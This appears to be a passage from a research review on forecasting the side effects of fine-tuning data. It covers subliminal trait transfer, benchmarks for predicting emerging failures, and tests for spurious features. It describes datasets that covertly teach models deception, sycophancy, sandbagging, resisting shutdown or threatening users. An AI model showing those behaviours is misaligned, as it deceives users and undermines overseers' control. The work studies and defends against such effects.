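As with benchmark forecasts, a developer using MDF has to choose the test questions in advance. The researchers knew that the datasets might affect favourite animals, leaders and places, but someone who received only the panda numbers would have no reason to ask about animals.

A forecaster who asks the right question may still miss a change by counting only the expected answers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which introduced the Reagan, New York and UK data, reports that training on pro-Stalin text could make a model favour Lenin, a change that counting only answers naming Stalin would have missed. The paper also notes that its text isn't strictly subliminal, because the answers keep faint associations with their subject. Success on these three datasets is therefore weaker evidence about hidden signals than success on number sequences.

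Two recent methods try to recover a hidden trait without requiring anyone to name it first. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for written prompts that reflect what the data will teach, and found suitable ones even for preference pairs chosen with Aden-Ali and colleagues' score. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) fine-tunes the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then looks for a direction in which all the trained models moved by a similar amount. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should shift each model similarly, while the skills taught vary between datasets. Because this method requires several training runs, it can expose a hidden trait in a suspect teacher but can't predict the change before training.

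### Predicting changes in 265 values

Developers are also less likely to miss a trait if they test for many at once. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, published *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* in July 2026. The study covers 265 values, which are considerations that influence answers to subjective questions, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health.

They used an existing test of 43,960 questions, each of which forces a choice between two values. For every question, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value. A judge model compares the tested model's answer with these samples to decide which value it favours. The researchers then turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players:

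$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}}$$

The score $b_i$ is higher for values that win more often, especially against other strong values.

They first followed Olmo 3 7B through its training. The values changed most during the SFT stage that taught it to follow instructions and during DPO, less during an earlier SFT stage on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers a program could check. SFT raised values related to safety, such as suitability for a user's age, and DPO lowered them again. This agrees with Goodfire's finding that Olmo 3's preference data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests.

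To predict such changes, the researchers represented each training example in three ways.

| Method | What represents an SFT example | What represents a DPO pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The change in activations that would most reduce the training loss | The same |
| Activations | Training response minus the model's own response | Chosen response minus rejected response |
| Text embeddings | The same differences, using a separate embedding model | The same differences, using a separate embedding model |

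The gradient method draws on *Concept Influence* (2026), which uses trait vectors and gradients to trace behaviour to training data. For each value, the researchers also calculated a vector from the test's sample responses. They projected the average training example onto all 265 vectors, ranked the results and compared that ranking with the ranking of the actual changes.

Most of the correlations were positive across models that included Llama fine-tuned on bad financial, medical and sports advice. Activations gave the most consistent results and worked better than embeddings for DPO, but embeddings worked better for SFT, which suggests that the values in many SFT datasets are visible in the text. Some predictions failed, and the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

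Training Olmo on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. The text embeddings represented the examples as ordinary programming and did not predict this drop, but predictions from the model's activations correlated moderately with the actual changes.

Using only 1% of each dataset gave similar forecasts, so the signal seems to be spread across many examples. A small sample would still be a poor way to find rare habits. A 1% sample of Dolci, for example, would include only two or three pairs from a typical prompt cluster.

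The average also obscures examples that change the model in opposite directions. Olmo became safer when the researchers trained it on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, than when they trained it on the whole collection. When they kept only the half of a dataset that opposed its overall effect, the model's values changed less and the forecasts were less accurate.

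### Why the ranking is easier to predict than the size

A value may not rise even if its projection is positive. The sample responses behind a value vector may share features unrelated to the value, such as a chatbot's usual tone, and many datasets would align with those features. Suppose a dataset's projections are 5 for caution, 4 for humour and 2 for luxury, and shared features account for 3 points of each. Without those points, the projections are 2, 1 and −1. The original ranking is correct, but luxury will fall even though its original projection is positive. The method therefore compares values with one another, and assumes that the shared part is similar in each vector.

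Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem by comparing the effects of many datasets on the same trait. A developer could use such results to convert a projection difference into an expected score, but would first have to train the same model on several datasets and measure the outcomes.

The strength of a change also depends on how long training lasts and how the model behaved beforehand. Olmo's values changed more after DPO on the full dataset than on a sample of about 16,000 pairs. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in that sample, the projections changed sign but not size. But the swapped pairs, which rewarded refusal, had a larger and more predictable effect than the originals. Olmo had already learned to be cautious during SFT, so reinforcing that behaviour was easier than reversing it.

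For DPO, comparing the chosen response with the rejected one can even predict a change in the wrong direction. In the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer, but it became less safe. On an invented safety scale, the rejected responses might score 2, the chosen ones 5 and Olmo's own answers 8. Training would then favour the safer response in each pair while pulling Olmo from 8 towards 5. The projection difference used for SFT avoids this error because it includes the model's own response.

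### The role of refusal

Many of the 265 values rise and fall together because they depend on how often a model refuses requests. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the sample responses that most strongly support the value are consistently refusals. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, which is the share of these most supportive responses that are refusals. Among 12 leading models, Claude models tended to rank values with high refusal scores highly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them low.

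A good match across 265 values is therefore less impressive than hundreds of separate correct predictions would be. Someone who knew only that a model would refuse more often could get much of the ranking right by predicting that the high-refusal values would rise and the others would fall. The activation method sometimes did better than a ranking based on refusal scores alone. It could also predict whether refusals would increase or decrease, which the scores cannot do.

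The researchers then wrote a new version of the test with questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and sample responses without refusals. The changes still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. Refusal therefore seems to be part of a broader shift between cautious and permissive behaviour. Using only the main directions the value vectors shared sometimes gave slightly better forecasts than using the full vectors.

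The datasets of bad financial, medical and sports advice also lay along nearly the same line in this simplified space, and the three Llama models trained on them ranked their values similarly. The method correctly placed these datasets on the less cautious side but did not predict that the models would become openly misaligned.

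## Asking a language model to forecast side effects

Activation methods need access to a model's internals, which a developer who fine-tunes a proprietary model such as GPT-4.1 doesn't have. A simpler approach is to show the training data to a language model and ask what training on it will do. This needs only the text of the data, and the forecasting model's own training data may already include descriptions of cases like the insecure-code experiment. Two collections of training runs from 2026 can be used to measure how often these forecasts are right.

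### A benchmark of yes-or-no questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will meaningfully increase a particular failure mode, such as deception. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

Ten of the datasets have a narrow flaw, such as hiding uncertainty in financial answers or giving deliberately shallow coding help. Six contain accurate answers to factual questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat. In most of these, flawed examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

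To measure each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. In a sycophancy question, for example, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four answers calls this an excellent strategy. The model answers every question 20 times before training and 20 times after. Its score is the share of misaligned answers.

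With 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Harmless training data can also shift a model's answers slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore say that a failure has "emerged" only if the rise passes two tests. It must be consistent across questions, with *p* < 0.05 on a Wilcoxon test, which compares each question's score before and after training. The average rise Δ must also exceed a threshold:

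$$\Delta>\mu+K\sigma$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six factual datasets caused in the same model. The researchers choose *K* separately for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless training runs would exceed the threshold.

Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy score by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and *K* is 2. The threshold is then 1 point. A dataset that raises the score from 3% to 3.8% doesn't count, but one that raises it to 4.5% does if the rise is consistent. This rule separates the effect of a dataset's content from the effect of fine-tuning in general, which the New York forecasts in the previous section failed to do. A "yes" can still mean a small change, since the score rose by less than 2 points in about one in seven of the positive test cases.

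The test simulates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants a forecast for a stronger one. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets, which left 2,336 cases for building a forecaster and 426 for testing it. Every test case pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset. However, six of the nine held-out datasets are versions of UltraChat, so the test cases are less varied than their number suggests.

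### Scoring the forecasts

The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or about 22%. A forecaster that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time, so ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of skill.

The Brier score measures how close the forecast probabilities are to what happened:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

The forecast probability is $\hat p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 0 gives a score of 0.22, and always forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25. Always forecasting the base rate does better than either:

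$$0.22\times(1-0.22)^2+0.78\times(0-0.22)^2\approx0.17$$

A forecaster wouldn't know the exact rate in the test set, but using the 25% rate from the training cases gives almost the same score. A useful forecaster should therefore score well below 0.17.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well forecasts rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Giving every case the same forecast yields an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1. AUROC doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are realistic, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged but could make the Brier score much worse.

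### Asking frontier models directly

Chen and colleagues asked 17 frontier models to predict whether a failure mode would emerge after training. Each model received a definition of the failure mode, ten sample test questions, 100 training examples, a description of the model to be trained with its current scores, and the rule for what counts as emerging. The forecasts' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, where chance is 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Showing two of the models up to 350 training examples didn't improve their forecasts.

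The models forecast better when they were also given the same dataset's effects on weaker models. The AUROCs of three frontier forecasters rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the improvement coming from the first weaker model's results. This method is a form of proxy run, though, because someone has to train a weaker model on the dataset before making the forecast.

The researchers also fine-tuned Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, as a forecaster. Training it on past outcomes raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it on its own written reasoning, filtered to keep only reasoning that had led to a good forecast, gave an AUROC of 0.542. This doesn't show that reasoning is unhelpful, because the training data contained too few examples of failures emerging. Inkling tended to predict "no", so most of the reasoning that passed the filter came from cases where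 no failure emerged.

### The decomposed forecaster

The decomposed forecaster, the best method in Chen and colleagues' study, divides the forecast into four inputs and combines them with a formula fitted to past training runs.

The failure mode's base rate, α, is the share of past training runs in which that failure appeared. Some failures are far more common than others, regardless of the training data.

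Two more inputs come from reading the dataset. GPT-5 typically samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples, looks for suspicious patterns and writes a report of up to 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples, and scores how coherently the data push a model towards each failure mode. The first input, γ, is the score for the failure being forecast. The second, *B*, is the highest score for any of the failures, which the researchers call "broad spillover". They included it because narrow flaws can cause broad misalignment, so a dataset that strongly encourages deception might also increase sycophancy.

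The last input, *b*, is how often the model chooses the misaligned answer before training. The forecaster can measure it through an ordinary chat interface.

A logistic regression turns the four inputs into a probability. Each input is first rescaled to show how many standard deviations it lies above or below its average in the training cases. The fitted formula is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha+2.40\,B-0.50\,\gamma-0.19\,b$$

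If every input is average, *s* is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If *B* and γ are both one standard deviation above average, *s* rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, the forecast reaches 71%.

γ and *B* are almost the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can give one a large positive weight and offset it with a negative weight on the other. The negative weight on γ is therefore not good evidence that data which encourage deception make deception less likely. Leaving γ out made the forecasts no worse.

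The table compares this method with simpler ones. The scores for the constant forecasts follow from the 22% base rate.

| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.22 | 0.500 | 0.17 |
| Failure mode's base rate (α) | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and model's starting score (α and *b*) | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Inkling trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given all four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
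| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The decomposed forecaster's Brier score is about 22% lower than that of a constant forecast of 0.22. Given the same inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so unrealistic that its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's.

A developer using the decomposed forecaster would still face many false alarms. It was right 69.7% of the time on the version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of case, it would detect about 66 of the 95 real failures in the full test set and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about four in ten warnings would be correct.

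### What reading the dataset adds

Ranking cases by the failure's base rate (how often it usually emerges), with no information about the dataset, worked better than asking any frontier model directly. The frontier models may have done poorly partly because they lacked these base rates, which the decomposed forecaster had learned from more than 150 training runs, each tested for 14 to 16 failures.

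About five-eighths of the language model's improvement over the constant forecast comes from the base rate and the starting score, which don't require reading the data. These two inputs lower the Brier score from about 0.17 to 0.148, and reading the dataset lowers it further to 0.134.

Reading the data matters more when choosing between datasets. If a developer wants to know which of five datasets is most likely to cause sycophancy, the base rate of sycophancy doesn't help because it is the same for all five. When Chen and colleagues calculated AUROC separately within each failure mode, the base rate scored exactly 0.5. Adding the model's starting score raised this to 0.700, and reading the data raised it to 0.792.

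Within a single dataset, reading left the AUROC unchanged at 0.841, because the base rate already shows which failures are common. Only the starting score differs between models, and its effect is weak. The forecaster therefore mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with little information about how a particular model will respond. Yet in the training cases, the interaction between model and dataset accounted for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes.

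The result also depends on which models and datasets the researchers hold out. When they repeated the procedure with 200 random splits, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. All of these tests used supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples.

### Filtering data with a forecast

A forecast is more useful if it also helps a developer repair the dataset. Chen and colleagues gave a classifier a forecast of the failures the data might cause, and the forecaster's reasons, and asked it to delete the responsible examples. In their first test, half the examples were harmless, a quarter were sycophantic and a quarter showed sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The classifier found 21% of the sandbagging examples with the forecast and 2% without it. Rewording the instructions raised the figure without a forecast to 9%.

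They then filtered 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content checks. The forecast-based method deleted 244 of them. Four models trained on the rest gained less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on all 1,000, and none did better with any other kind of editing in the main comparison. One of those other edits deleted half the conversations at random, about twice as many as the forecast-based method, so deleting 244 at random is a fairer control. The table shows the average rise in misaligned answers across 15 failure modes, in percentage points, counting any fall as zero.

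| Model | All the data | Forecast-based deletion | Random deletion of 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than choosing what to delete. The effects are also small. The researchers consider a change of half a percentage point too small to matter in practice, and only Qwen3.5-4B's score improved by more than that.

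They also tested the GPT-4.1 models with Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 held conversations of up to 30 turns with each model and rated how concerning its behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82, the model trained on all the data 2.95, and the model trained on the filtered data 2.91. The difference of 0.04 between the two trained models is too small to distinguish from chance, even with 1,500 conversations per model. In conversations of at most ten turns, filtering showed no benefit.

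UltraChat may contain too little harmful material for filtering to make much difference. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, deleting data based on forecasts reduced the rise in misaligned answers by 26% on one model and 59% on another. But they measured this only with multiple-choice questions. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee report that deleting examples of an unwanted habit, such as bold formatting, from other post-training data often had very little effect on Olmo models.

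### A collection of surprising datasets

The ten flawed datasets in AlignmentForecastBench contain the flaw that the forecaster has to find. A harder test would use datasets whose effects have no visible connection to their content, but until recently researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets. In 2026, Ye and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released 6,575 of them as DSSE-1 ("datasets with surprising side effects").

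Most of the datasets contain about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses. Each dataset has one of eight target behaviours, which include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, answering as if from the nineteenth century and preferring academic careers. In one dataset, the examples answer everyday questions, but a model trained on them responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

The researchers measured each dataset's effect, naturalness and surprisingness. They tested whether training on the dataset increased the target behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, by having Claude Opus 4.8 score the trained model's responses to between 75 and 96 test prompts. To count as an increase, the average score had to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model's score, and at least three responses had to show the behaviour. To measure naturalness, another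 model compared pairs of datasets and chose the one in each pair that looked more like real post-training data. Surprisingness was the share of three GPT-5.6 models that failed to choose the target behaviour from the list of eight after reading the dataset. All three failed on 20% of the collection.

Many of the effects are weak. In one dataset about threats, only three of 96 responses counted as examples of the effect. All three replied to users who had made threats, and one mostly repeated the user's threat. A model this small may have confused its role with the user's.

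Ye and colleagues trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on every dataset to test whether the effects were specific to Qwen3-1.7B. The target behaviour rose above the base rate in all five models for 72% of the datasets. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effects all three GPT-5.6 models had predicted and 53% for those that all three had missed. Surprising effects are therefore less likely to carry over to other models, although they often do.

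The 72% may partly reflect what fine-tuning does regardless of the dataset. The researchers later found that training on ordinary data also raised some behaviours above the base rate. In a follow-up collection, DSSE-1.1, they therefore added a requirement that each dataset's effect exceed the average effect of 40 random samples of ordinary data by at least three standard deviations. They don't report how many of the datasets would transfer to all five models under this stricter rule.

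Some effects also failed to recur when the researchers trained the same model again. They retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1, and only 66% passed the stricter rule a second time, while 75% passed the original base-rate test. Scores from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.96, so most effects were about the same size both times, and many of the failures were weak effects close to the cut-off. A forecaster can't be expected to predict whether such a borderline case will pass.

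### Can researchers predict the effects?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets from DSSE-1 and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

After the study, the team retrained models on these datasets and found that the average dataset increased about four of the eight behaviours. They therefore counted a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset had increased. This raised the score for random guessing to 50%. The researchers scored 63%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%.

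Someone who always answered "resisting shutdown" would score 67%, higher than the researchers did, because it was a correct answer for 43 of the 64 datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on almost any of their datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it normally answers with disclaimers or standard refusals.

Counting only each dataset's target behaviour removes this advantage, because the study included eight datasets for each target.

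| Method | Any increased behaviour is correct | Only the target is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The target-only scores are better evidence of skill than the 86%. They show that the frontier model learned something from the data, since a constant answer would have scored only 12.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol made three predictions for each dataset, or 192 in total, and 110 of them named the target. Of the other 82, 64 were "resisting shutdown", and 44 of those counted as correct. If those 44 had counted as wrong, the 86% would have been about 64%.

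The researchers did only slightly better than chance under both scoring rules, and even that advantage is uncertain with so few predictions. The model received every example, while the researchers saw ten at first, chose to see more in only 35% of cases, and took a median of 2.6 minutes. The study shows that a model can beat a brief human inspection, but a specialist with a day to study the data might do much better.

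The model's 57% doesn't show how well it would do on all of DSSE-1. The researchers grouped datasets by how many of the three GPT-5.6 models had identified the target (none, one, two or all three) and selected equal numbers from each group. This fixed the three models' average accuracy on the sample at 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, though at a lower reasoning setting. A different selection could have produced a much higher or lower score.

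GPT-5.6 Sol did well on DSSE-1 but no better than chance on AlignmentForecastBench, which is a different task. Every dataset in DSSE-1 is known to have an effect, and the forecaster only has to choose it from a list of eight. In AlignmentForecastBench, it has to predict whether training will increase a particular failure by more than an unstated threshold. A model could be good at recognising that a dataset encourages emotional behaviour and still be unable to predict whether the effect will exceed the threshold. Developers usually need to know both what the effect will be and whether it will be strong enough to matter, and they rarely have a list that is sure to contain the answer.

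Forecasts can be misjudged if only the target behaviour counts as correct. Among the 540 retrained datasets, 96% of those that reproduced their target behaviour also increased at least one of the other 17 behaviours in DSSE-1.1. When Ye and colleagues accepted any increased behaviour as correct, the share of datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models got wrong fell from 44% to 28%. Some datasets had therefore seemed surprising because forecasters named a real effect other than the target.

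### Can a model forecast its own training?

A model might be able to forecast the effects of its own training better than an outsider could, if it has information about itself that others lack. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work found models are better at predicting any model that resembles them. Since every model resembles itself most closely, this could explain the advantage even if models have no private information about themselves.

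Predicting the effects of future training is harder than predicting current behaviour. When Chen and colleagues asked each model to forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly below chance. These models were weaker than the frontier forecasters, so they may be poor forecasters in general. A better test would compare each model's forecasts about itself with forecasts about it from a different, equally capable model.

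Another problem is that training a model to predict itself can change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models became much better at predicting how they had behaved before this training, but their behaviour had since shifted. On one test, training had also made the model's behaviour more typical, so the average behaviour of other models predicted it better. Part of the model's apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from its becoming easier to predict.

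### Examples in the prompt

A developer could put training examples in a model's prompt and see how it answers other questions, instead of asking for a forecast. This method, called in-context learning, takes far less compute than fine-tuning. Both can teach a model to follow the examples' pattern on similar questions, but they often produce different answers to unrelated questions, which is where side effects appear.

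Testing examples in a model's prompt can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate the effects of fine-tuning on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models given the same new information by each method could generalise more flexibly from the prompt, so a developer who relied on in-context learning might overestimate what fine-tuning would teach. With insecure code, a developer would have underestimated the effect, because examples in the prompt didn't reproduce the broad misalignment that fine-tuning had caused. Other narrow examples can make models broadly misaligned from the prompt too, according to a paper by Nikita Afonin and colleagues that *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites.

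One reason for the difference is that examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights. A prompt may also hold only a small sample of the dataset, while fine-tuning can go through all of it several times.

Researchers have tried to close the gap by training a model to answer as it would after fine-tuning. They first fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each of many small datasets and record how each copy answers questions on other subjects. They then show the original model a few examples from one dataset, ask it one of those questions, and train it to give the same answer as the copy fine-tuned on that dataset. If this works, the model can forecast the effects of a new dataset from examples in the prompt, without being fine-tuned on it.

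In the main experiment, the datasets contained slightly harmful advice on 100 subjects, such as careers and finance. The researchers used 50 subjects for training and the other 50 for testing. A model with 4 billion weights learned to predict how harmful the fine-tuned copies' answers would be. It did better than untrained in-context learning and than baselines that used real results but ignored either the training subject or the test subject. A model with 0.5 billion weights did not beat those baselines.

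The task was fairly easy, because anyone who noticed that bad career advice led to bad financial advice could guess the rest. A second experiment, on a 14-billion-parameter model, used everyday preferences and beliefs that seemed unrelated. The method also worked there, but many of the links were again easy to guess. For example, a model that said it wanted to be an artist also said it dealt with stress through creative activities.

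The researchers then looked for effects that people couldn't predict, but failed to reproduce any in models with up to 14 billion weights. They suspected the models were too small. DSSE-1 now contains thousands of candidates that affect a model with 1.7 billion weights, so researchers could try the same method on those whose effects recur after retraining.

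## Finding the spurious features a trained model uses

A developer can test a trained model directly instead of guessing what it has learned. Two simple tests show whether the model relies on a feature that someone already suspects. Unsuspected features are harder to find, and language models probably rely on many of them, because their training data contain more patterns than anyone could list.

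### Comparing groups

One test compares the model's accuracy on examples where the suspected feature goes with the right answer to its accuracy on examples where the feature goes with the wrong one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset for this purpose called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds against a forest.

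The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024). The accuracies are invented.

| Bird and background | Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 97% |

On new pictures with the same mixture as the training data, this model's accuracy would be 97.8%. On the test set, where half the birds have the background that is unusual for their kind, it correctly classifies 98.6% of the pictures with the usual background and 83.4% of the others. That gap suggests the model uses the background. Comparing birds of the same kind gives better evidence, because waterbirds are rarer in training and might be harder to recognise on any background. A land background lowers accuracy on waterbirds by 37 percentage points, and a water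 background lowers accuracy on landbirds by 9.

The real results were similar. A standard image classifier fitted every training picture and scored 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on its worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, the average fell to 93.8% and the worst group's accuracy fell to 6.7%. The average fell much less because they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

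The same gap appeared in text. On MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group, defined by the correct label and the presence of words such as "never".

A group comparison requires someone to label the suspected feature in every test example and to collect enough examples where it conflicts with the answer. Sagawa and colleagues could make as many test images of waterbirds on land as they needed, but a developer working with real conversations usually has to find or write such examples.

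### Changing one feature

The other test changes only the suspected feature and checks whether the answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a score for image classifiers. If feature *c* went with class *j* in the training data, the score is

$$S_{c,j}=\Pr\big[f(x+c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big]$$

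where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for a picture without the feature and *x* + *c* is the same picture with the feature added. Suppose a model assigns 200 hand X-rays to age groups other than "before puberty", and adding a hospital's tag switches 180 of them to that group. The score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a score above 0.85 as reliance on the feature and a score below 0.1 as no reliance.

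Changing one feature of a text while keeping the correct label the same is harder, since deleting "never" from a sentence can reverse its meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses GPT-4o to rewrite each text to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and a different model to check the result. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. But a rewrite can alter other properties of the text, and it often removes several suspected patterns at once, so the change in the tested model's answer is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

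Small changes in wording can have large effects on a chatbot's answers. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether a simple sum was correct, repeating each wording 20 times. It always answered "no" to "Is it accurate that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it valid that 2+5=7?". It also always answered "no" when the sum was in digits ("Is 2+5=7?") and never when it was in words ("Is two+five=seven?"). The model can do the arithmetic, since in a similar case it called 5+8=13 incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The wording controls the answer, but the researchers tried dozens of versions and found no clear rule for which property of the wording matters.

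### Features nobody suspects

Both tests require a suspected spurious feature. Explanation methods, which show what a model's answer depends on, might identify one. Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds. Feature attribution highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on concepts the user supplies. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced the answer.

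They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after planting one of three features in the data: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When they knew which feature to look for and used pictures that contained it, attribution maps highlighted the tag and the stripes, but the blur was hard to detect even then. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose pictures that contain it, and on ordinary pictures none of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on a planted feature. Attribution maps also highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it.

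The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who weren't warned about spurious features, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those using concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2.

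These results cover image classifiers and a few methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective. Some later researchers instead use a program that proposes many features and tests each one.

In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains a negation. The researchers run these programs on the dataset and keep those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. They select examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the trained model still chooses that label unusually often, they test the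 pattern by rewriting examples.

Ten patterns from MultiNLI passed the statistical tests. BERT, a language model older and much smaller than today's chatbots, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern had an odds ratio of 10, meaning that the odds of its associated label were ten times as high when it was present, so a search of the dataset before training would have ranked it as a serious risk.

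The method also gave sensible results on film reviews. Words of praise or criticism correlated strongly with the labels, but removing them had no significant effect in any of the 13 cases tested. Each rewrite had to keep the review's overall opinion, so GPT-4o presumably replaced one favourable expression with another, and a model that understands both should give the same answer.

Patterns found this way can also replace hand-labelled groups. On a dataset of toxic comments, the method recovered six of the eight labelled demographic identities, such as religions, without seeing the labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier work reached with hand-labelled groups. However, a true-or-false program can't easily express a topic or a style, so the method would miss many of the patterns that language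 models learn.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for unexpected associations in models that retrieve images. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and another model lists the items in each caption. For each item *e*, the researchers compare its share of the top search results with its share of the whole collection:

$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

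When the model AIMv2 searched a collection of faces for "person", the item "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common in the top results than in the whole collection. In a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction, which suggests that they come from the models rather than from one set of pictures.

Parent and colleagues prove that the direction of Δ is right on average even if the captions are biased, as long as the captioner detects each item better than chance. The proof assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rate in the top results as elsewhere. The method can't find anything the captions leave out, which might include a subtle background blur. Even when Δ is high, the item itself may not have caused the ranking, because images of smiling faces, for example, might also have better lighting.

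### Searching for misplaced behaviour with SURF

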